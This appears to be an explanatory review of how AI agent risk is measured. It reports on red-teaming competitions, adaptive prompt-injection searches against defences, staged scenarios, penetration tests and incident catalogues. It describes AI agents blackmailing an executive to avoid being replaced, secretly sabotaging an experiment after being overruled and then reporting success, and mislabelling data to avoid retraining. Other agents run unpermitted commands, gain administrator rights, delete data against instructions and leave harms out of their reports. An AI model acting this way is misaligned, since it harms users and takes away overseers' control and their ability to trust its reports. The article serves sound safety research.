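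The formula overestimates the risk when some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.5 had a true success rate of 1.42% in the 13 scenarios that participants broke and zero in the other 24. If people tried all the scenarios equally often, the average would still be 0.5%. But the chance of breaking one randomly chosen scenario within 100 attempts would be 27%, not the formula's 39%. It would never exceed 35%, however many attempts the attacker made. Zero is probably too low for the unbroken scenarios, since each received only about 320 attempts on this model, so the true chance after 100 attempts is likely between 27% and 39%.

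Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. For several models, Dziemian and colleagues saw successes accelerate between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempt, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

Reuse also makes the number of successes a poor measure of how many different weaknesses exist. The organizers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new. One participant's template, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research that found that a bigger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack.

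Luck also affects the results, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, the rerun success rate was only somewhere above 50%. The competition ran each attack once, so a recorded success or failure might have come out differently on another run. In a different challenge, Gray Swan required each attack to work in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. That rate isn't comparable with the 12.8% above, partly because participants in that challenge could also read the models' reasoning and the judges' criteria.

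### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can pass by recognizing those attacks, or others much like them, without becoming better at stopping new kinds. An attacker facing the defence can keep changing the attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

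One of their methods was an automated search. A language model proposes attacks, a program tries them on the agent, and a second model scores how close each one came. The first model then receives the scores and tries to improve on the earlier attacks, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The results below come from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection:

| Model and defence | Scenarios broken by one fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search |
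|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard is a separate program that screens text for signs of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the text it read. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had information about how the defence worked.

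The fixed attack had one try per scenario and the search had up to 800, so some of the increase between the two columns may come from the extra tries rather than the method. Trying 800 different attacks without feedback would have separated the two effects. However, the search often needed far fewer than 800 tries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 13.

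As a group, people did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence were tested in both the contest and the search. At least one participant succeeded in every combination (100%), while the search succeeded in 69%. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others scored below the search. The 100% is therefore the combined result of many attackers, and a company facing one determined attacker should expect a lower rate.

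The contest also shows that a success rate per submission can mislead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the agent had no defence and 23.8% succeeded when a detector called PromptGuard screened its input. The detector probably did not make the agent easier to attack. Participants may have practised on the undefended version first, or the two versions may have attracted people of different skill.

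Some defences don't depend on recognizing attacks. In a few systems, the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so a planted instruction can't add a new call. But such an agent can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as carrying out the requests in an email. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

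*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues for competitions on the grounds that competitors keep adapting to their targets as real attackers do, whereas a fixed list of attacks becomes less informative as models learn to resist it. By July 2026 this had become a practical problem for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving them little to measure. OpenAI responded by training a model to attack its other models.

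### From competitions to deployed agents

A competition's success rate estimates how well a model resists motivated attackers under that competition's rules. In the indirect injection competition, participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone who sends a malicious email would normally have to guess both. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models.

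Other rules limited attackers, who could plant text in only one place and couldn't follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of single attack. That is reasonable as far as the attackers' information goes, but the rates average over participants of very different ability, and an expert with the same information could succeed considerably more often.

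A smaller public challenge suggests how much the setting affects success rates. Willison (2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. At Opus 4.5's competition rate of 0.5%, about 30 would have. The assistant ran a newer model, Opus 4.6, and its instructions explicitly prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. Attackers also averaged only three attempts each, compared with 585 in the competition. The result is encouraging for that assistant, but the challenge tested only one secret and only attacks sent by email.

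Organizers are starting to test systems that are closer to real products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the indirect injection competition returned in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week contest, with large prizes, for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software around the model in a finished product. Results from that contest should reflect some of the protections that were switched off in the earlier one. In October, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

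The published rates for individual models go out of date quickly. In a December 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025), an organizer of the 2025 challenge, already described some recent models as making "incredible progress". Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Its headline figures for these two models measure whether people can get help from them with chemical or biological weapons and whether they cheat on tasks, so the figures can't be used to update the prompt injection rates.

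Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded, and most inputs aren't attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rare in their search of the web, and prompt injection accounts for a small share of the harm recorded in the field. Multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails an agent reads would therefore greatly overstate the expected number of failures. A competition can't show how often agents encounter attacks in deployment, because every attempt in it is an attack.

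## Staged scenarios and penetration tests of real products

Some red-team demonstrations aim mainly to show that a failure can happen, more than how often it happens. In a staged scenario, researchers write a fictional situation in which an agent could do harm and watch what the agent does. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

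In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known one, an agent at a fictional company learns from emails that the company plans to replace it with another AI system. It also learns that an executive is having an affair, which it could use to stop the replacement. The news site iAfrica gives the share of runs in which each model resorted to blackmail:

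| Model | Blackmail rate | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Original |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Original |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% | Original |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Modified |
| o3 | 9% | Modified |
| o4-mini | 1% | Modified |

Anthropic adjusted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because they had misunderstood the original prompt, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

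Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, was among the journalists who led with the highest figure, which is the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in one scenario designed to provoke it. Anthropic described the experiments as stress tests and said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. In mid-2025 probably few agents had the access and motive that the scenario supplied, so the lack of known cases was only weak evidence that agents wouldn't act this way.

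### The critique from the UK AI Security Institute

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticized research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals people did not intend). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

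Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The prompts are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

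Another complaint is that many studies lack an adequate control condition, a comparison run in which only the suspected cause is different. In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after the researchers told them to, which might show only that models follow instructions. Similarly, a model that receives contradictory instructions about shutting itself down may obey either one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the contradictory instructions explain the shutdown result, which sounds dangerous only because of the scenario.

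Critics also object that the blackmail scenario was contrived. It put the agent under strong pressure and closed off other ways of meeting its goal, although the agent could still have accepted its replacement. Nobody knew whether the same models would use blackmail in a more ordinary situation.

This is a good reason not to treat the 96% as a forecast, but a contrived test can still reveal a disposition. If a developer believes that its training has taught a model never to harm people for its own ends, one clear counterexample refutes that belief, however odd the setting. Waiting for a natural example would mean waiting until agents had enough authority to do real damage. How strong this argument is depends on whether the cause of the failure is also present in other settings.

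### Where the blackmail came from

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, suggests that the blackmail behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training. The Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers argue that in the blackmail scenario the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters behave in its initial training text, including science fiction.

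Two results support this explanation. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

This gives some support to each side of the dispute. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors, whose conduct on stage doesn't predict how they behave elsewhere, and the model does seem to have been playing a part. But the training gap that a contrived test helped Anthropic find was real, and it could have affected other agents with tools.

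However, a test's results become harder to interpret once developers train against it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but its average misbehaviour rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader one.

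Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate in the tests, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so its near-zero rate was poor evidence of how it behaves in general.

### What newer models do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. They wrote simulated deployments, ran them with an automated auditor that played the other characters, and read the transcripts. When a scenario produced a striking failure, they ran it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models.

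| Failure | Highest count | Models with none |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an AI training run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 10 of 12 |
| Altering company records in a way that could hide fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 2 of 13 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 6 of 13 |

In the sabotage scenario, the agent's manager had overruled its objection to an experiment. In one run, Gemini replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only after the manager asked direct questions.

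A count of zero in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A different version might have elicited sabotage from a model that looked safe.

The scenario about confidential information shows how much results depend on the details of a test. In the researchers' main example, Opus 4.5 gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her draft a question for outsiders. Yet it scored zero in the later 20-run comparison, which used a revised version of the scenario and counted only information that the model sent out itself.

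One of their experiments has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. A model labelled transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached that kind of penalty to the "compliant" label instead, the error rate fell to 3.3%. Both prompts used the same transcripts, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Other developers' models made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

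By 2026 there was also a real case of an agent pressuring a person. Lynch and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library after he rejected its contribution. The agent was trying to make him reverse the decision.

### IBM's penetration tests

Staged scenarios leave out most of the software around a real agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary products in 2025.

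One product read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. An outsider who could only file a report could hide instructions in it that the model received but a person viewing the page could not see. The testers used such instructions to influence the proposed fixes. They also got the agent to run commands of their choice on its host machine, even though it was supposed to run only commands on a permitted list. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

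The other product let users build agents with a tool for running Python code. The testers gained control of the container where the code ran. It had unrestricted internet access, held sensitive certificates, and still stored data from earlier sessions.

The tests also revealed mistaken assumptions about safeguards. The GitHub assistant's developers said that a user who tagged a report for the agent had consented to anything it then did, but the user might not have seen the hidden instructions. The company's monitoring system didn't flag the malicious commands because they came from a trusted internal service, a weakness that a competition with simulated tools could not have found.

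Both tests are strong evidence that these products had serious flaws, but they can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are. IBM's team tests systems regularly and chose two to describe, without reporting how many other agent products it tested or how many of those had no serious flaws.

The team examined OpenClaw's February 2026 code to see whether security had improved. The project had added several protections, including approval lists and sandboxes for some tools. But its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with all the owner's privileges, so a prompt injection could in theory make the agent disable its own defences. The approval rules were so complicated that owners could easily misconfigure them.

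This review covered a different, open-source product, so it can't show whether the two proprietary products, or proprietary agents in general, became safer. Testers could find out whether the two products did by repeating the original tests on their current versions.

### Ordinary errors

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced errors, such as a missing file, a dead web link or a refused permission, then looked for unsafe attempts to get around them. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity.

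Some agents searched through unrelated private files, turned off security checks on web connections, or emailed strangers. In one run, an agent that lacked permission to read a file discovered that it could obtain administrator rights. It used them to print the machine's settings, which exposed the file's secret and the researchers' access key.

The researchers also ran the tasks without errors, and in 406 successful runs they found one action of medium severity and none of high severity. This is good evidence that the errors triggered the unsafe behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because it includes only successful error-free runs, while many of the tasks with errors were impossible to complete properly.

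A different mix of tasks could also have given quite a different average from 64.9%, because the study's design implies that about 43% of the runs with errors involved a dead web link. A language model identified the unsafe actions, and when the researchers gave 150 of the flagged runs to a second model, it agreed in 82% of cases. If the second model was always right, the rate would fall to about 53%, before adding any unsafe runs the first model missed.

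Even so, the result matters for the missing trigger rate, because most agents with web access probably meet dead links much more often than they meet attackers. Multiplying 64.9% by the number of errors would overstate the danger, because the researchers gave several of the agents full access to a machine and many deployed agents have tighter limits. Such failures may also go unnoticed, since the agents omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity actions they had carried out from their final reports.

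These tests can have real consequences. In a trial run, a dead link led an agent to search a researcher's public files, where it read a safety test containing requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation also took unauthorized actions online.

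### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when an experiment suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The suppression might have affected the model in other ways, but the result suggests that the original 0% was too low.

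Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. A March 2026 OpenAI study examined "metagaming", its term for models reasoning about hidden scoring or monitoring. A model may correctly conclude that it is being tested but wrongly guess that the examiners want it to follow every instruction, including a harmful one. It would then fail the test by doing something it might not have done in ordinary use.

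Between a late stage of training and release, o3's results moved in opposite directions on two of OpenAI's tests. In one, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the other, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the second test had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing its reasoning down.

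Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test may not remove every run in which it recognized one, since a model can recognize a test without saying so. The remaining runs may also be too few to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight. With so few runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

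### Tests built from production traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid artificial scenarios. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real conversations.

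When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, close to the 5.4% of real ones it flagged. It flagged at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests. As Summerfield and colleagues point out about similar experiments, identifying tests when asked isn't the same as being aware of a test while taking it. But unprompted metagaming was also rare in the simulation, at 0.08% of conversations, compared with 0.12% in real use and up to 76% in conventional tests.

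The forecasts were useful but uneven:

| Measure | Result for the simulation | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, where it changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) | Prompts that had caused trouble before: right in 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Predicting GPT-5.4's rates, all categories | Closer in 11 of 20 | Assuming no change from the previous model |
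| Predicting GPT-5.4's rates, where they changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer in 8 of 11 | Assuming no change from the previous model |

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well, though this is based on only 13 cases. Across all 20 categories, its rate forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test software and the production system. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

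These forecasts concern chatbot conversations. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. In a separate trial, the researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex. One model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and read-only access to some services. A second model tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions, and did no better than chance. That shows the simulation was realistic, but a new model may take actions unlike any in the old session, which leaves the simulator with less information on which to base its responses.

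A more basic limit of sampling is that it tends to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI therefore considers conventional tests better for rare but severe risks. A staged blackmail scenario, for example, can reveal a failure that sampling would almost certainly miss. Sampling is much better for estimating how often common failures occur.

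### What makes a demonstration informative

A control condition matters most when researchers claim to know why an agent failed. Lynch and colleagues could attribute the wrong labels to the stated consequence because it was the only thing they changed. IBM's testers needed a control less, since an outsider doesn't take over a company's server by chance.

Readers also need to know how hard the researchers searched for a failure. If an agent fails in one run out of 1,000, a team that runs it 1,000 times independently has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the team publishes only the failure, readers can't distinguish this agent from one that fails every time. The search includes discarded scenarios and earlier versions of the scenario that produced the failure, as well as the final runs.

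A test's configuration should resemble one that people use, and censuses can help check this. Jha and colleagues gave several agents full access to a machine because they believed many users do the same. Anthropic's usage records offer some support for this belief, because experienced Claude Code users often let the agent act without approving each step. That isn't the same as giving it unrestricted access, though. Researchers can also start from a real incident and change one condition at a time, which combines a realistic setting with a control.

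Finally, researchers should report unsuccessful attacks and the models that didn't fail. Lynch and colleagues published the transcripts of all their 20-run comparisons, including runs where nothing went wrong, so others can check their classifications. Releasing materials doesn't guarantee comparable results, however. All 22 red-teaming studies that Baek and colleagues examined released code, data or other materials, but they measured success in different ways and seldom tested defences against attackers who adapt.

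## Incident catalogues and controlled replications

Incident catalogues collect reports of agents that failed in ordinary use or in tests. Researchers can use them to check whether the failures that red teams demonstrate are the ones that cause harm, but only among failures that somebody noticed and published.

### The Agent Incident Registry

For their Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic papers and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation. The quotation confirms that the source made a claim but does not establish that the claim is true. A single deleted database and a malware campaign with many victims each count as one record.

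Each record has one label for how the event became public and another for whether it involved realized harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

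Disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 records but only 5 realized harms, while field attacks and unprovoked failures account for 202 records and 179 realized harms. One of the first group's 5 harms came from a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people without their consent.

### Why 24% is not a risk estimate

Kumar and colleagues base their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, which excludes, for example, cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Of these records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

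It would be easy to conclude that about a quarter of agent failures hurt someone. But 242 of these records are disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve realized harm, and only 94 are field events, which usually do:

$$\frac{81}{336}=\underbrace{\frac{94}{336}}_{28\%}\times\underbrace{\frac{78}{94}}_{83\%}+\underbrace{\frac{242}{336}}_{72\%}\times\underbrace{\frac{3}{242}}_{1\%}\approx 24\%$$

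If researchers had published twice as many similar findings, the share would have fallen below 15% without making anyone safer.

A few prolific publishers strongly affect the share of records with realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and removing it raises the share from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). The 40% is no better an estimate for deployed agents than the 24%, because it describes a different selection of published reports.

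The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Much of this gap arises because disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among field events alone, harm appears in 6 of 7 records about assistants and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but we can't tell from these records whether it does.

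Analysts also can't easily combine the registry with a census of configurations. The field for tool access is blank in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them don't describe how any safeguards performed. Analysts therefore can't check whether agents with unrestricted computer access, for example, make up a larger share of the agents in harmful incidents than of deployed agents.

One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels when checking them, so the study has no measure of agreement between independent reviewers. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

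### The comparison with InjecAgent

A registry can help show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that combines 17 user tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. They matched these cases to three of the registry's 12 types of system: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. Every case is a prompt injection, so an agent could pass the whole benchmark and still delete a database without any attack, as the Replit agent reportedly did.

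Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the registry's 92 failures that had no adversary. Their counts imply that 44 of the 92 involved physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, so the total overstates the gap for language-model agents. The registry has 38 unprovoked failures in which a generative system acted, and 34 of them resulted in realized harm.

InjecAgent is meant to test prompt injection, so the gap is hardly a flaw in it, but the gap matters when a developer cites a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. The number of records in each category also shouldn't determine how many tests that category gets, since the number depends on who publishes.

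### The mismatch in ROGUE-AI

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected incidents to recreate them. Their project, ROGUE-AI, started with 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, corrected 76 records, and found two that their sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

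The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by an agent led to the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The two largest groups look very different:

| Evidence | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated on released products | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Harm in the field | 72 | 10 | 2 |

The demonstrated prompt injections mostly disclosed data (44 of 76), whereas the most common harm in the field was data loss (32 of 72). In the field, agents most often acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that should have required a check. For example, one owner told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

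Language models assigned the labels, but mislabelling can't explain the contrast. Another model relabelled the 72 field incidents without seeing the first labels, and in 66 cases it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker. Even if there was an attacker in all six of the other cases, 56 incidents would still have none.

How the groups are defined explains part of the contrast. The first group consists of attacks, so almost all of its incidents have an attacker. Another 28 incidents came from vendors' own evaluations, where attackers were rare. Counting these as demonstrations too lowers the share with an attacker from 99% to about three-quarters. The definitions don't explain why prompt injection accounts for only 2 of the 72 field harms.

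In the main analysis of Kumar and colleagues' registry, field attacks account for 44 of the 81 realized harms, compared with 10 of 72 in ROGUE-AI. Some of this difference probably comes from criminals who use agents as tools. The registry can include agents that an adversary operates, while Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. They also put 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports in a separate group. Even if all 10 caused harm, only 20 of 82 incidents in ROGUE-AI would have an attacker, so the two catalogues would still disagree. The claim that most realized harm has no attacker is therefore less secure than it would seem from ROGUE-AI's figures alone.

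### Rebuilding an incident with a control

An incident report usually names a cause, but a single event can't show that the cause made the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore build two offline versions of each incident. The incident version contains the hazard that the report blames. The matched control has the same task and tools but lacks the hazard. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

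$$\tau_M=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hazard present})-P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hazard removed})$$

This is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from many studies of AI scheming.

An AI agent writes the incident version and the control from the published sources, and a model from another company reviews them. Before the main test, a deliberately reckless script has to cause harm in the incident version but not in the control. A program then checks the files, payments and sent mail to determine whether each run caused harm. It does not use the tested agent's own account, which is often wrong. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

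The researchers made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs. A few comparisons were imperfect. For instance, seven replications that reproduced the harm had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard.

### The Replit example

Reports of the July 2025 Replit deletion blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The replication turns this into an ordinary programming task:

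1. The agent's instructions declare a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A user then reports that the search for executives in a demonstration application is broken.
2. A file in the project says that the tests and the live site share a database.
3. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records.
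4. In the control, the same tests create their table in a temporary database, and running them does no damage.

Careful programmers normally run tests after a repair. The agent can therefore destroy the data without any hostile aim and without an attacker.

Across the models, the agents erased the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that the shared database caused the losses in the replication. It doesn't establish that Replit's agent lost the data by running tests, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

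Models also differ widely around the average. GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in its six original incident sessions or in 60 repeats, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Wang and colleagues also tested two released products, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither product erased the records in its three sessions, and both models asked for permission because of the freeze. "About half" is therefore a poor forecast for someone using one of these products, though six sessions are too few to show that they are safe.

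Both products did reproduce another incident, in which an agent reorganizes a folder where some files are empty placeholders for documents stored online. The agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals, so the documents are lost. Each product did this in all three of its incident sessions, and neither lost a file in the controls. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cause this loss when the researchers tested it in their own software.

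### Why the agents went ahead

Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of harm by changing one thing at a time in the replications that each model failed most often. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Adding a note after each tool's output that stated the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. In the Replit case, the note said that the tests would erase the production database. With a neutral note of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions.

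Repeating the user's rule helped much less, with the harm rate still at 67% to 80%. The agents often seem not to have connected the rule with their next action. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions examined, the agent had already received evidence of the hazard in tool output but never named the hazard before acting.

The warnings are hard to use because somebody has to know about a hazard to write one. A company that knows its tests erase live data would do better to give them a separate database. For hazards that nobody has spotted, requiring user confirmation is more promising. In the replications that tested it, a simulated user who approved only actions the task called for prevented all harm. But GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence, and real users may approve requests less carefully than the simulated one.

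### What the replication rates measure

The 18% to 33% range estimates only how often agents fail when the hazard is present, because every incident session contained the hazard by design. It doesn't measure how many real projects run their tests on a live database, which researchers could begin to estimate by scanning configuration files in code repositories.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. The five main models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models caused harm in another 23 without any changes. Another 16 produced harm only after further rounds of diagnosis and repair, in which the researchers, for example, gave the agent more turns or restored a missing product detail. The 89% shows that most of the reported failures are possible for some model, but current models fail less often than that.

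Results for individual incidents are less reliable than the average. To check the method, a second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at similar rates in the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) and the old ones (11 of 33), but whether the incident repeated was the same in both versions for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Luck could explain some of the disagreement, since each version was run only about three times. The rest could come from details missing from the original reports, which each builder had to fill in.

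Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. A red team with a limited budget would therefore probably learn more by testing one model in many environments than by testing many models in one.

### Do demonstrations study the wrong risk?

In ROGUE-AI, prompt injection makes up 76 of 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of 72 field harms. Wang and colleagues recommend adding hazards without an attacker to safety benchmarks, and their evidence supports this well, since defences that look for planted instructions can't prevent failures that involve none. But there are at least three other explanations for the near-absence of prompt injection from the field reports, so the figures don't show that it is a small risk or that red teams concentrate on the wrong problem.

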